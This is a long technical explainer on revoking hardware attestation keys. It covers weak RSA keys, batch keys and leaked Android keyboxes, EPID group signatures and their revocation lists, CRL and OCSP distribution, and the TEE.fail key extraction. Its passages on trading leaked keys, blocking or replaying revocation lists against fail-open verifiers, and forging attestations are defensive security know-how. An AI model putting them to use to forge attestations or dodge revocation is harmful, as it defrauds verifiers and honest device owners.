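At $22,000 a card, breaking every card in Estonia would have cost an attacker about $17.6 billion. But the government could not tell which cards, if any, somebody had broken, so it had to replace the keys on all of them. Separate keys limited how many cards an attacker could break for a given sum, but did not reduce the number that needed new keys.

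Estonia also benefited from acting early. As far as anyone knows, nobody had calculated a cardholder's key by the time the renewals began. If thieves had held thousands of cardholders' keys by then, renewing from home would have been unsafe for the same reason it is unsafe after a shared key is copied, and holders might have had to visit a police office with a passport.

### New keys or a new algorithm

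RSA itself was sound in both the Debian and the ROCA cases. When the only fault is in how a device makes its keys, the repair is to correct the software and have the device make new ones. It can keep the same algorithm, and verifiers need no new code. (An attestation key that the chip derives from a sound secret in its fuses is also replaceable in this way, but if the weak secret is itself in the fuses, the chip cannot change it.)

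Estonia changed algorithms because nobody could correct the code on cards it had already issued. A TPM with corrected firmware could keep using RSA.

If the algorithm is weak, a new key is as weak as the old one, so the device has to be able to run a different algorithm. The manufacturer has to issue certificates for the new keys from authorities whose signatures are still safe, and every verifier has to be able to check them. On some chips the algorithm is in firmware, and an update may be enough if the chip has the memory and speed for the new algorithm. On others it is in the circuits or in startup code that nobody can change, so the owner has to buy a new chip.

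A key can also become too short, even if the algorithm is sound, because factoring gets easier as computers and methods improve. A device that can only handle short keys then needs replacing, just as it would if the algorithm had failed.

### Attacks on 1,024-bit RSA

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA keys, which some old devices still use. Antipov (2026) describes both in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

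An attacker can forge a signature without learning the private key. The attacker first gets the device to sign about four billion values of the attacker's choosing, then does a long calculation to produce the forgery. One group carried out this attack in September, using 1,380 core-years over five months. Two AI agents at DeepMind later repeated it with the same key, using 391 core-years over 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores. They needed less computing mostly because of better code and organisation. DeepMind simulated the signing device in software, whereas the September group used a real hardware security module.

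The attack is poorly suited to attestation. A chip that signs ten times a second would need almost 13 years to answer four billion requests. More importantly, Antipov notes that the attack does not work in this form if the device hashes the message itself. A chip making an attestation normally does so, and the requester chooses only a small part of the report, such as the nonce. A manufacturer's old signing server would be a better target if it signs quickly and accepts data that somebody else has prepared. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the September technique also lowers the estimated security of longer keys, of 2,048 and 4,096 bits, in some uses.

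DeepMind's other result matters more for per-device keys, because it would make factoring many of them cheaper than factoring each one separately. The attacker does one large preparatory calculation, which costs about as much as breaking a single key, and can then break each further 1,024-bit key for about a thirtieth of that. If A is the cost of factoring one key by itself, the average cost for k keys is

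A/k + A/30

The average work to break a key has the form F/k + c, as in the previous section. Even if each device's key is perfectly random and unrelated to the others, work spent breaking one key still helps break the next.

*Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) presented the idea before DeepMind did. It calculates that the cost per key grows roughly as L<sup>1.704</sup> in a large batch, against L<sup>1.976</sup> for a single key, where L is a quantity that rises with key length. This estimate describes how costs grow for very long keys and does not give the cost of breaking a 1,024-bit key.

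DeepMind's figure of a thirtieth comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has built the system. Even if it works as predicted, factoring the keys would still be expensive. Antipov estimates that factoring one 1,024-bit key directly takes 500,000 to a million core-years. At the lower figure and the same five cents per core-hour, the preparation would cost about $219 million and each further key about $7.3 million. Factoring a 1,024-bit key with the ROCA flaw costs about $55.

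Nobody has publicly factored an ordinary 1,024-bit RSA key, but public efforts are getting closer. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, recounts that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, then factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. A maker of devices with 1,024-bit keys should plan to replace them if it hasn't already. US standards have long barred new signatures with keys that short. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, says that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. The chips that sign attestations on current Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware use elliptic curves, so advances in factoring do not affect their attestation keys.

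### Buying hardware that can change

It is less certain that those elliptic-curve keys will last. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies see no immediate threat to the public, and that neither they nor the government have named the algorithms. Until someone names them, owners of attestation hardware cannot tell whether it is affected.

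Quantum computers are a longer-standing worry. None is yet large enough to break RSA or elliptic curves, but one that was would break both, so governments are moving to post-quantum algorithms designed to resist such attacks. The US National Security Agency warned in December that buying equipment without this protection could "require costly hardware replacement", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agency suggested larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. A presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2031 to move the digital signatures in their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the whole migration. A chip bought in 2026 could easily still be running in 2031.

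Attestation has one advantage over encryption here. An attacker who records encrypted data today may be able to read it in ten years, and no later upgrade can prevent that. A forged attestation is useful only while verifiers accept the old algorithm, so if a manufacturer moves its devices to a new algorithm and verifiers stop accepting the old one before it is broken, a later break does no harm. But a verifier that keeps accepting old signatures to support devices that cannot be upgraded will also accept forgeries.

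The replacement algorithms may also need replacing. Johnson reports that Anthropic also found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, although they are not serious enough for anyone to stop using the algorithms. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) quotes two recommendations that Estonia made after its own repair. Buyers should plan for a change of algorithm when they choose a card, and the capacity for updating cards both remotely and in person should be expanded. For an attestation chip, following this advice would mean including room for a second signature algorithm and a tested way to switch to it, and the manufacturer has to provide both before it sells the chip.

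## How can a device be revoked if its signatures do not identify it?

If a device has its own certificate, the manufacturer can easily revoke it by adding the certificate's serial number to a list. But the same certificate identifies the device to everyone who checks it. If a phone showed one certificate to a bank, a dating site and a newspaper, the three could compare records and see that they had the same customer. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for logging in with a phone or security token instead of a password, warns that attestation keys can link a user's separate online identities this way.

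### One key for 100,000 devices

The simplest way to protect privacy is to give many devices the same attestation key, so that a signature shows only that one of them made it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind these login tokens, tells manufacturers to do this, and Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata* gives the guideline as at least 100,000 devices per certificate. The Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation* describes skilled engineers at a test event who had misunderstood and were making a new certificate for every token. Google's Langley found tokens that seemed to break the rule and planned to have Chrome replace their certificates with random ones.

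As with any shared key, one theft affects the whole batch. Bindel, Gama and colleagues write in *To attest or not to attest, this is the question* that every server then has to stop trusting the batch's certificate and owners need new tokens. The people writing the standard disagreed about how large a batch should be. Ackermann objected to making it a manufacturer's whole output, because a maker of ten million devices would have to revoke all ten million after one theft. Lindemann (2019) wanted an upper limit of perhaps a few million, since a key is also more worth stealing when more devices share it.

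Even with batches of 100,000 devices, revoking a few stolen keys cuts off many devices. Ten million devices make 100 such batches. If thieves extract keys from ten devices chosen at random, the keys will come from an average of 9.6 different batches, and revoking them will cut off about 956,000 devices.

The harm to token owners is limited because a website normally checks the attestation only when someone registers a token. Existing logins use other keys and can continue to work. However, the owner of a revoked token may be unable to register it with any new site that requires attestation. W3C notes that a manufacturer might install new attestation keys through a firmware update, but if it cannot, websites may never be able to trust those tokens' attestations again.

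### Android's leaked keys

Google used the same arrangement for phones. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that makers of devices with Android 8.0 or later had to install a Google-supplied batch attestation key in the factory. Google originally planned to put the address of a revocation list in each certificate, but found this too inflexible and replaced it with a single public list of bad keys. The list marks each key as revoked (permanently) or suspended (temporarily) and can give a reason.

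Google has needed the list because keys have leaked. Manufacturers receive the key and its certificates in a file known as a keybox. *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide by A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, explains that the file on a finished phone should be encrypted so that only that phone's secure hardware can use it. But the hardware can often accept an unencrypted keybox for testing. Some manufacturers or their suppliers have used unencrypted files outside testing, which Google forbids but has no practical way to check for automatically in every product. Anyone who can read such a phone's storage can copy the key without attacking the chip.

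People trade these files online. The typical user has modified their own phone and wants it to pass an app's checks. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for mass fraud because criminals would need a steady supply of fresh ones and phishing is cheaper. Community reports suggest that Google often revokes a traded key within days or a couple of weeks. Some sellers advertise "VIP" keys that last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises readers to doubt these claims.

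According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the company learns of leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, finding keys on social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. It usually revokes a key within several days, but may wait if it can first give the affected phones new keys securely. It also considers how many phones the revocation would affect. This gives a thief a reason to prefer a key from a popular model, because Google has more reason to hesitate before revoking it.

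The other phones in the batch fail the same checks, even though their owners have done nothing wrong. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* warned that these owners could lose access to protected video and perhaps to Google Pay, and that only the manufacturer could repair their phones.

### New certificates every two weeks

Google's replacement is called Remote Key Provisioning. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how it works.

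1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware. The manufacturer sends the public key to Google, and the private key never leaves the phone.
2. When the phone goes online, it generates several attestation key pairs and signs a request for certificates with its permanent key.
3. Google checks that the request comes from a phone it knows and certifies the new keys. The server that checks the phone's identity does not see the attestation keys.
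4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app, and asks for more when the certificates expire or it runs out.

Bires expected certificates to last up to two months. By August 2026 the phones were changing keys every 14 days, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026). If Google learns that a phone is compromised, it can refuse to issue that phone new certificates without affecting anyone else's. The phone soon has no certificates left that verifiers will accept. Google can also give a phone new keys once its owner has fixed the fault.

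In 2022 Google planned to require the system from Android 13, but the change took longer. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only remote provisioning. Many older phones still have factory keys, which cannot rotate, so in 2026 verifiers must still handle batch keys and check Google's list. A-SIT Plus suggests services with stricter needs could accept only phones with remotely provisioned keys.

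The system's privacy protection makes it harder to revoke a phone whose attestation key has been copied. If someone finds the copied key online, Google can revoke that key, but Bires says the company cannot trace it to the phone that requested it. A thief who has also copied the phone's permanent key could keep requesting new certificates until other evidence identified the phone. Refusing certificates therefore works best when Google knows in advance which phones are unsafe, for example because they run software with a known flaw.

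Two organisations that issue digital documents to the same app could still recognise a phone if it created keys for both within the same 14 days. Users also have to trust Google to keep its servers' records apart. Google says it keeps no lasting record of the certificates it signs, and independent auditors review the infrastructure. Bindel and colleagues note that any such authority must not reveal which device holds which key, must not certify impostors, and must be online when a device needs it.

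### Signing as one member of a group

Cryptography can provide anonymity without relying on an authority to discard its records. Privacy groups and data protection authorities strongly criticised the first specification for TPMs, the security chips in many PCs, because every attestation identified the machine that made it. In response, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen designed direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which became part of version 1.2 of the TPM specification. In DAA, the chips in a group have different private keys but share one public key, so a verifier can tell that a member of the group signed, but not which one.

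Part of each member's private key is a secret number f. With every signature, the device sends a base B and a tag

K = B<sup>f</sup>

computed in a mathematical group where nobody can practically work backwards from B and K to f. The tag is what makes revocation possible. For a small example, do the arithmetic with remainders after division by 23:

| Device | Secret f | Tag when B = 2 | Tag when B = 4 |
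|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Honest device | 5 | 9 | 12 |

(With numbers this small, anyone could find f by trying every value. A real group has about 2<sup>256</sup> elements.)

If the device picks a new random base for each signature, its tags look unrelated and nobody can link its signatures, so it can be blocked only after its private key has become public. DAA also allows a "named base", which the device calculates from the verifier's name. The device then sends that verifier the same tag every time, so the verifier can recognise and block it. However, Brickell and Li (2007) note in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that the verifier cannot warn others, because the device has a different tag for each of them, and that privacy advocates disliked letting a verifier link a user's visits.

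Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Brickell and Li developed at Intel, keeps the random bases and adds a way to revoke a device using one of its signatures. Intel later used EPID for attestation in SGX.

### How a device joins without revealing its key

The original EPID used RSA-style mathematics and needed 2,800 bytes for a signature. The version in Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, needs 257 bytes at a higher level of security. It relies on a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two groups and multiplies their exponents:

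e(u<sup>a</sup>, v<sup>b</sup>) = e(u, v)<sup>ab</sup>

The issuer, here Intel, picks a secret number γ. The group's public key contains the fixed elements g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, and w = g<sub>2</sub><sup>γ</sup>.

1. The device picks two random numbers, f and y′, and sends the issuer C = h<sub>1</sub><sup>f</sup> · h<sub>2</sub><sup>y′</sup>. It also proves that it knows f and y′, without disclosing them.
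2. The issuer picks random numbers x and y″, calculates A = (g<sub>1</sub> · C · h<sub>2</sub><sup>y″</sup>)<sup>1/(x+γ)</sup>, and sends back A, x and y″.
3. The device adds y′ and y″ to get y. Its private key is (A, x, y, f).

Intel never learns f, because for every possible f there is some y′ that would have produced the same C. The device, for its part, cannot make A by itself, because that requires γ. It can check that A is correct with the equation

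e(A, w · g<sub>2</sub><sup>x</sup>) = e(g<sub>1</sub> · h<sub>1</sub><sup>f</sup> · h<sub>2</sub><sup>y</sup>, g<sub>2</sub>)

This holds because w · g<sub>2</sub><sup>x</sup> is g<sub>2</sub><sup>γ+x</sup>, and its exponent cancels the 1/(x+γ) in A.

To sign, the device has to show that it has numbers satisfying this equation, and that the f in them is the same f as in its tag. It cannot just send A, which Intel would recognise. Instead it picks a random number a, sends the disguised value T = A · h<sub>2</sub><sup>a</sup>, sets b = y + ax, and proves that it knows x, f, a and b such that K = B<sup>f</sup> and

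e(T, g<sub>2</sub>)<sup>−x</sup> · e(h<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>)<sup>f</sup> · e(h<sub>2</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>)<sup>b</sup> · e(h<sub>2</sub>, w)<sup>a</sup> = e(T, w) / e(g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>)

which is the earlier equation rewritten in terms of T.

The part of the proof about K shows roughly how a device can prove that it knows the number f without revealing it. The device picks a random r and calculates R = B<sup>r</sup>. It hashes R together with the message and the other public values to get d, and sends s = r + d·f. The verifier checks that B<sup>s</sup> = R · K<sup>d</sup>. Adding r hides f, and including the message in the hash ties the proof to that message.

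### EPID's revocation lists

The **private-key list** contains the secret f of each exposed key. For every f<sub>i</sub> on the list, the verifier calculates B<sup>f<sub>i</sub></sup> and rejects the signature if the result equals K. In the small example, a signature has B = 4 and K = 8. The list contains 7, and 4<sup>7</sup> leaves a remainder of 8, so the signature came from the stolen key.

To add an entry, whoever manages the list must have the device's private key. Intel does not know its customers' private keys, so it cannot use this list to cut off a customer it dislikes. But a stolen key cannot be revoked this way if the thief never publishes it. An entry also ends the device's anonymity, because anyone with the key can test old signatures and pick out the ones the device made. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty, although it falls on the chip's owner as well as the thief.

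The **signature list** is for stolen keys that nobody else has seen. Each entry is the pair (B<sub>i</sub>, K<sub>i</sub>) from a signature that investigators have tied to a thief. The verifier sends the list to the device before it signs, and for each entry the device has to prove that

K<sub>i</sub> ≠ B<sub>i</sub><sup>f</sup>

where f is the same secret as in its new tag. If the listed pair is (2, 13), the honest device calculates 2<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 9. Dividing 9 by 13 (in remainder arithmetic) gives 6. The device raises that to a secret random power, say 3, and sends the result, 9, with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Anything except 1 shows that the device did not make the listed signature. The thief's calculation gives 13 divided by 13, which is 1 whatever power the thief chooses. One listed signature therefore blocks everything the stolen key signs from then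 on, although nobody has learned the key or which device it came from.

The difficulty is finding a signature made with the stolen key. In Brickell and Li's example, a server gives each genuine device its own key for decrypting films. A thief uses a stolen EPID key to get a film key, then puts it in a program for copying films. Investigators extract the film key from the program, look up which signature obtained it, and add that signature to the revocation list. This works because each film key is unique and the server recorded which signature obtained it. If a thief used a forged attestation to get a password that a thousand honest machines also received, investigators who found the password online could not tell which signature was the false one. A verifier also cannot look for a key that signs suspiciously often, because the tags are unlinkable.

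A verifier also cannot check an old signature against a newer signature list, because the device proved only that it was absent from the list it received. The verifier can still check an old signature against a newer private-key list.

The **group list** contains whole groups, and verifiers reject every signature from a group on it. The manager only needs to know which group has the problem, but revoking it also cuts off the group's honest members. Revoking the whole group is the only remedy if somebody steals the issuer's secret γ, because the thief can then create new members with values of f that no other list contains. The honest devices have to join a new group. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes a milder form, in which the issuer regularly changes the group's public key and lets only members in good standing update.

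### What longer lists cost

The main computation in EPID is exponentiation, raising a group element to a very large power. Without any revocation lists, a device needs four exponentiations to sign, and a verifier needs three exponentiations and one pairing to check the signature. The totals below are based on Brickell and Li's figures for the computation each extra entry adds.

| Entries | Private-key list: device | Private-key list: verifier | Signature list: device | Signature list: verifier |
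|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 13 | 34 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1,003 | 3,004 | 2,003 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 100,003 | 300,004 | 200,003 |

If an exponentiation takes the device a millisecond, a signature list with 1,000 entries adds three seconds to every signature, and one with 100,000 adds five minutes. The signature also gets longer, because it contains a proof for each entry. Combining the proofs reduces the extra work to two exponentiations per entry for the device and one for the verifier, but the work still grows in proportion to the length of the list. With ordinary certificates, the device does no extra work, and a verifier can look up a serial number almost as fast in a list of a million as in a list of ten.

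Each stolen key on the signature list slows down every honest device in the group. Brickell and Li accepted this, and used a list of ten entries in one comparison, because they expected revocations to be rare. A thief would have to attack each chip physically, and a lost or resold device does not need revoking. That expectation looks less safe after TEE.fail. A manufacturer can shorten the lists by using smaller groups, but each device is then anonymous among fewer others.

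### EPID in practice, and its end

In principle, anyone with the group's public key and the revocation lists could check an EPID signature. For SGX, however, Intel kept the group public keys to itself. As *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes, a verifier therefore had to send each attestation to Intel's service, which replied whether it was genuine. Intel could not tell from the signature which processor had made it, but it did learn which service was asking and when. *AGAPECert* (2022) lists other objections: some users did not want to leave decisions about trust to Intel, a single point of failure was undesirable in large distributed systems, and some protected computers had no internet access while they worked.

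EPID's anonymity also depends on the chip following the protocol. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues warn in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* that tampered hardware could use its signatures to leak identifying information or even the signing key. Each signature contains numbers that are supposed to be random, and a chip could instead choose them to encode its serial number in a form only its maker can read. The owner would still see a valid signature. The promise that even Intel could not trace a processor therefore depended on Intel's own hardware following the protocol.

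A future quantum computer could calculate f from B and K, and so link signatures recorded years earlier. Moving to a new algorithm would not restore the anonymity of those signatures.

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. Intel explained that many of the products that used it were no longer supported, and that newer ones work only with its other system, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). With DCAP, customers can check attestations themselves, and each processor has a certificate from Intel that identifies it.

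In a data centre this sacrifices little privacy, because the machine belongs to a company and its serial number gives no information about the people who use it. It also makes revocation much easier, as when Intel blocked the TEE.fail bot. Services that accept only listed processors need these certificates too, because an anonymous signature would not show which processor made it.

Phones and login tokens still need privacy. The first version of the Web Authentication standard allowed a form of DAA, but the second dropped it. *TokenWeaver* (2024) takes another approach, which aims to let a compromised device return to a trusted state after an update without letting companies such as Intel or Google track its owner. Bindel and colleagues adapted a simplified version for login tokens, so that one theft would no longer force a manufacturer to replace the whole batch. They avoided the full version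 because it needs blind signatures, where the signer does not see what it is signing, and nobody has yet standardised an efficient kind that would resist a quantum computer.

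## How does a verifier learn that a key has been revoked, and what if it is offline?

Revoking a certificate does not change the certificate. Its signature is still valid and its expiry date may be years away, so a verifier that has not received notice of the revocation will go on accepting it. Intel (2018) gives its certificates for individual processors a life of about seven years. Websites have had this problem for much longer than attestation systems, and most of the methods for notifying verifiers come from the web.

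### Lists and queries

The oldest method is a certificate revocation list (CRL). The authority that issued the certificates publishes a file containing the serial numbers of those it has revoked, the date of issue, the date of the next update, and a sequence number. It signs the file, so a verifier can get a copy from anyone and still detect tampering. Intel's design has three lists, one for its root and one for each of the two authorities that certify processors.

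Revocation lists can get long, because a revoked certificate normally stays on the list until it expires. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 active lists for the web, which together hold four million revocations in 300 MB, or about 75 bytes each. To save bandwidth, an authority can split a list into parts or publish a delta CRL, with only the changes since an earlier full list. Length has begun to matter for attestation too. In December 2025, Intel enlarged the protected program that checks attestations "to support long Certificate Revocation List" (Intel, 2025).

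A verifier can also check one certificate at a time, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). It sends the certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer, as with NVIDIA's status server for GPUs. The answers are small, but the authority that sends them learns who is checking which certificate. On the web, it can see which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, notes that the law could compel an authority to collect this information even if it didn't want to.

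Aas works for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that gives websites free certificates. At its peak in 2025, it answered 340 billion OCSP requests a month. Mozilla found that a typical request also delayed the browser's connection by 100 milliseconds.

The web has now largely given up on OCSP. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory in *Ballot SC063v4* (2023). Only one of the 29 issuers that voted was against. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025, and Mozilla chose Firefox 142 as the version to stop using OCSP for most ordinary website certificates.

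Privacy matters less for a GPU in a data centre, though a company might not want NVIDIA to know which machines it is using and when.

### Attached answers and compressed lists

A website can fetch the signed OCSP answer about its own certificate and send it to each visitor, which is called stapling. The visitor's browser then doesn't need to contact the authority. This would suit attestation, since the device already sends the verifier a bundle of evidence.

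Stapling doesn't protect anyone if an attacker can leave the answer out. Let's Encrypt therefore offered certificates with a "Must Staple" mark, which meant browsers should refuse the connection unless the server included an answer. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, it dropped the idea because few browsers ever supported the mark and popular web servers handled stapling badly enough to risk taking sites offline.

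Firefox instead uses a compressed list called CRLite. It fits all the web's revocations into downloads averaging 300 kB a day, with a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. The browser updates its copy every 12 hours and looks up certificates locally, so nobody else learns which certificates it checked. Chrome's daily list is 600 kB and covers only about 1% of revocations, which Google picks by hand.

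CRLite is so small because it stores two filters instead of serial numbers. A filter is a compact table that gives a yes or no for any certificate. The first filter flags every revoked certificate but also flags some good ones by mistake. Public logs record the web's certificates, so Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and build a second filter to correct them. Suppose 10 certificates out of 1,000 are revoked and the first filter flags those 10 and 15 good ones. The second filter then has to sort only 25 certificates. A chip maker has a record of every certificate it has issued, so it could do the same for devices.

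### Certificates that need no list

If a certificate lasts only a few days, the authority can decline to issue the next one instead of revoking the current one. The CA/Browser Forum's rules do not require authorities to revoke certificates that last seven days or less. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered all its users certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" that leaves many people exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days.

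Most websites still use longer-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt's default lifetime is still 90 days, but it will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. An industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029. Android also uses short lifetimes for device attestation keys, which last 14 days.

The drawback is that the device has to reach the authority regularly. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing its six-day certificates every two to three days, which leaves some time to fix a failed renewal. A chip that spends a month in a warehouse will come out without a valid certificate, even if its key was never stolen.

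### When no answer arrives

If a verifier requests a certificate's status and gets no reply, it can either accept the device anyway (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

Failing open keeps honest users working during an outage, but an attacker can cause an outage by blocking the status query. Someone impersonating a website can often do this because they already control the victim's connection. Ristić (2025) concluded in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that OCSP "is not making anyone more secure", because browsers either skipped the check or did it in a way that gave no real protection.

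With attestation, the risk depends on where the verifier is and how it gets its revocation lists. A thief in another country can't easily interrupt a bank's connection to Intel, but can easily block the lists if the verifier is in the thief's own data centre or gets them through a server the thief runs. Some attestation software still fails open. A bug report on Immunefi, a site for reporting flaws in blockchain software, describes a program that checks Amazon's revocation lists before registering protected machines, but carries on if the check produces an error.

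If the verifier fails closed, an attacker can no longer get a false machine accepted by blocking the query. But an attacker can now cause disruption by taking down the status server, because every verifier that depends on it will reject honest devices.

A sensible compromise is for the verifier to rely on the last good list until it reaches a certain age. Short outages then do no harm, and an attacker who blocks new lists gains only the time left before the old one expires.

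The attacker can also supply an old list. A list from the day before anyone discovered the theft has a valid signature, and the stolen key is not on it. A device that attaches its own status ("staples" it) can save its last "good" answer and keep sending it until it expires, which can take up to ten days under the web's rules. The nonce in the attestation doesn't prevent this, because the authority signed the status answer separately and earlier. The authority could include a new nonce in each answer, but it would then have to be online for every check, which stapling is meant to avoid.

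A verifier can also remember the highest list number it has seen and reject any list with a lower number. This prevents an attacker from replacing a new list with an old one, but the attacker can still keep a new list from reaching the verifier.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

Start counting when the thief first uses the key. Suppose somebody notices after N days, and the manufacturer takes another P days to investigate and publish a list with the key on it. The last list without the key may have come out just before that. If a verifier accepts lists up to A days old, it can go on using that one for another A days. The longest time for which the stolen key can work is therefore

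W = N + P + A

The table uses the earlier figure of 200 false attestations a day. The one-day publishing time matches the web's rule that a certificate authority must issue a new revocation list within 24 hours of recording a revocation.

| Time to notice | Time to publish | Oldest list accepted | Longest exposure | False attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 10 days | 41 days | 8,200 |
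| 30 days | 1 day | 12 hours | 31.5 days | 6,300 |
| 3 days | 1 day | 10 days | 14 days | 2,800 |
| 3 days | 1 day | 12 hours | 4.5 days | 900 |
| 30 days | 1 day | any age | up to 7 years | up to 511,000 |

If the theft goes unnoticed for a month, a shorter limit on the list's age helps only a little, reducing the exposure from 41 days to 31.5. If it is noticed in three days, the age of the list accounts for most of the exposure, and the shorter limit cuts the total by two-thirds. The worst case is a verifier with no age limit, which may accept the stolen key until the key's certificate expires.

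These are maximums. A verifier that downloads a new list every day will learn of a revocation within a day of its publication, whatever its limit. The limit matters when downloads fail or someone interferes with them.

For short-lived certificates, replace A with the certificate's lifetime, because the thief may have a certificate that the authority issued just before it stopped renewing. That is about 6.7 days for Let's Encrypt's shortest certificates and 14 for Android's. (It also assumes that the authority knows which device to refuse, which Google often does not.)

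### Offline verifiers and offline devices

An offline verifier, such as a server that checks the machines in a chemical plant, cannot detect a revocation until somebody brings it a newer list. Because the list is signed, it is safe to carry in on a memory stick. But if someone brings a list once a month, A has to be at least a month, or the server will start rejecting the plant's machines before the next delivery.

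If only the device is offline, a CRL still works, because the device doesn't need to receive the list. The verifier can reject a revoked device as soon as it reconnects, however long it was disconnected. Short-lived certificates are a problem, since a legitimate device cannot renew them while it is offline. Revocation lists have no effect on a device that never has to attest. Stopping such a device would require a mechanism inside the chip, such as an expiring licence.

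All these limits work only if the verifier has the correct date. If an attacker can set the verifier's clock back by a month, a month-old list looks new. An online verifier can send a nonce to a trusted time server and get back a signed statement containing the nonce and the time. An offline verifier has to rely on its own clock, but it can at least reject any date earlier than the one on the newest signed list it has received.

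Another difficulty is that a verifier can't always trust the dates on attestations that a disconnected device stores and delivers later. Suppose a plant loses its connection on Monday, the manufacturer revokes one machine's key on Wednesday, and the stored attestations arrive on Friday. One is dated Tuesday. It may be genuine, or a thief may have made it on Thursday and backdated it. A signed timestamp from a separate server inside the plant could rule out backdating, if that server is trustworthy. But the thief might have copied the key the week before, so the verifier also needs an estimate of when the theft happened, not just the revocation date.

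### Revoking one device among 10,000

*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these situations for factory equipment. One central controller collects attestations from many devices. Each device shares its own temporary key with the controller and numbers its reports, so a gap in the numbers reveals a missing report. From time to time the controller signs a checkpoint, a summary that fixes which reports it has received from each device and in what order. The system is mainly meant to avoid putting a slow post-quantum signature on every report.

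They revoked one identity in each group of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 devices, and all the other devices continued to attest. Replacing the temporary keys took about 35 microseconds per device, or 351 milliseconds for all 10,000. After a break in the connection, the controller needed 2.35 microseconds to add each stored report, so an hour's backlog from a device that reports every second would take less than nine milliseconds.

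The tests used seven Raspberry Pi computers, five of them acting as factory devices, so most of the 10,000 identities existed only in software. The timings cover only computation. A real factory would also have to discover the theft, tell the controller, and check that a device asking for a new key was genuine. Das and colleagues do not consider attackers who physically extract keys. Still, their results suggest that a lack of computing power will not prevent a factory from revoking one device and keeping the rest.

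They also tested restoring a device to an earlier saved state. In 150 trials, devices without special protection reused 19,200 report numbers, which would make it hard to tell old reports from new. Devices that anchored their numbering to a TPM counter, which can only go up, detected the old state every time and reused none. However, TPM memory wears out. Das and colleagues assumed it would survive 500,000 writes, which allows one update every 631 reports if a device sends one report a second for ten years. A verifier could use the same kind of counter to store the number of its newest revocation list, so that restoring an old backup would not make it accept a revoked key again. This would need far fewer writes than numbering reports.

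### TEE.fail and Intel's response

TEE.fail is a useful case for the exposure formula because most of the dates are public. On 30 September 2025, researchers announced WireTap, which affected Intel servers with an older type of memory. On 28 October, Chuang and colleagues announced TEE.fail, which extended the work to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

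The researchers copied the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated machine, using equipment costing under $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. With the key, the researchers forged an attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard checks still gave it the highest level of trust.

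The underlying weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so somebody watching the memory can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, whereas the server design can protect 1 TB. Fixing the weakness would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for that as unrealistic at present.

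In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD reports no plans for a mitigation, because it, like Intel, treats physical attacks as out of scope. On AMD's processors, the researchers took signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, not the processor's own attestation key.

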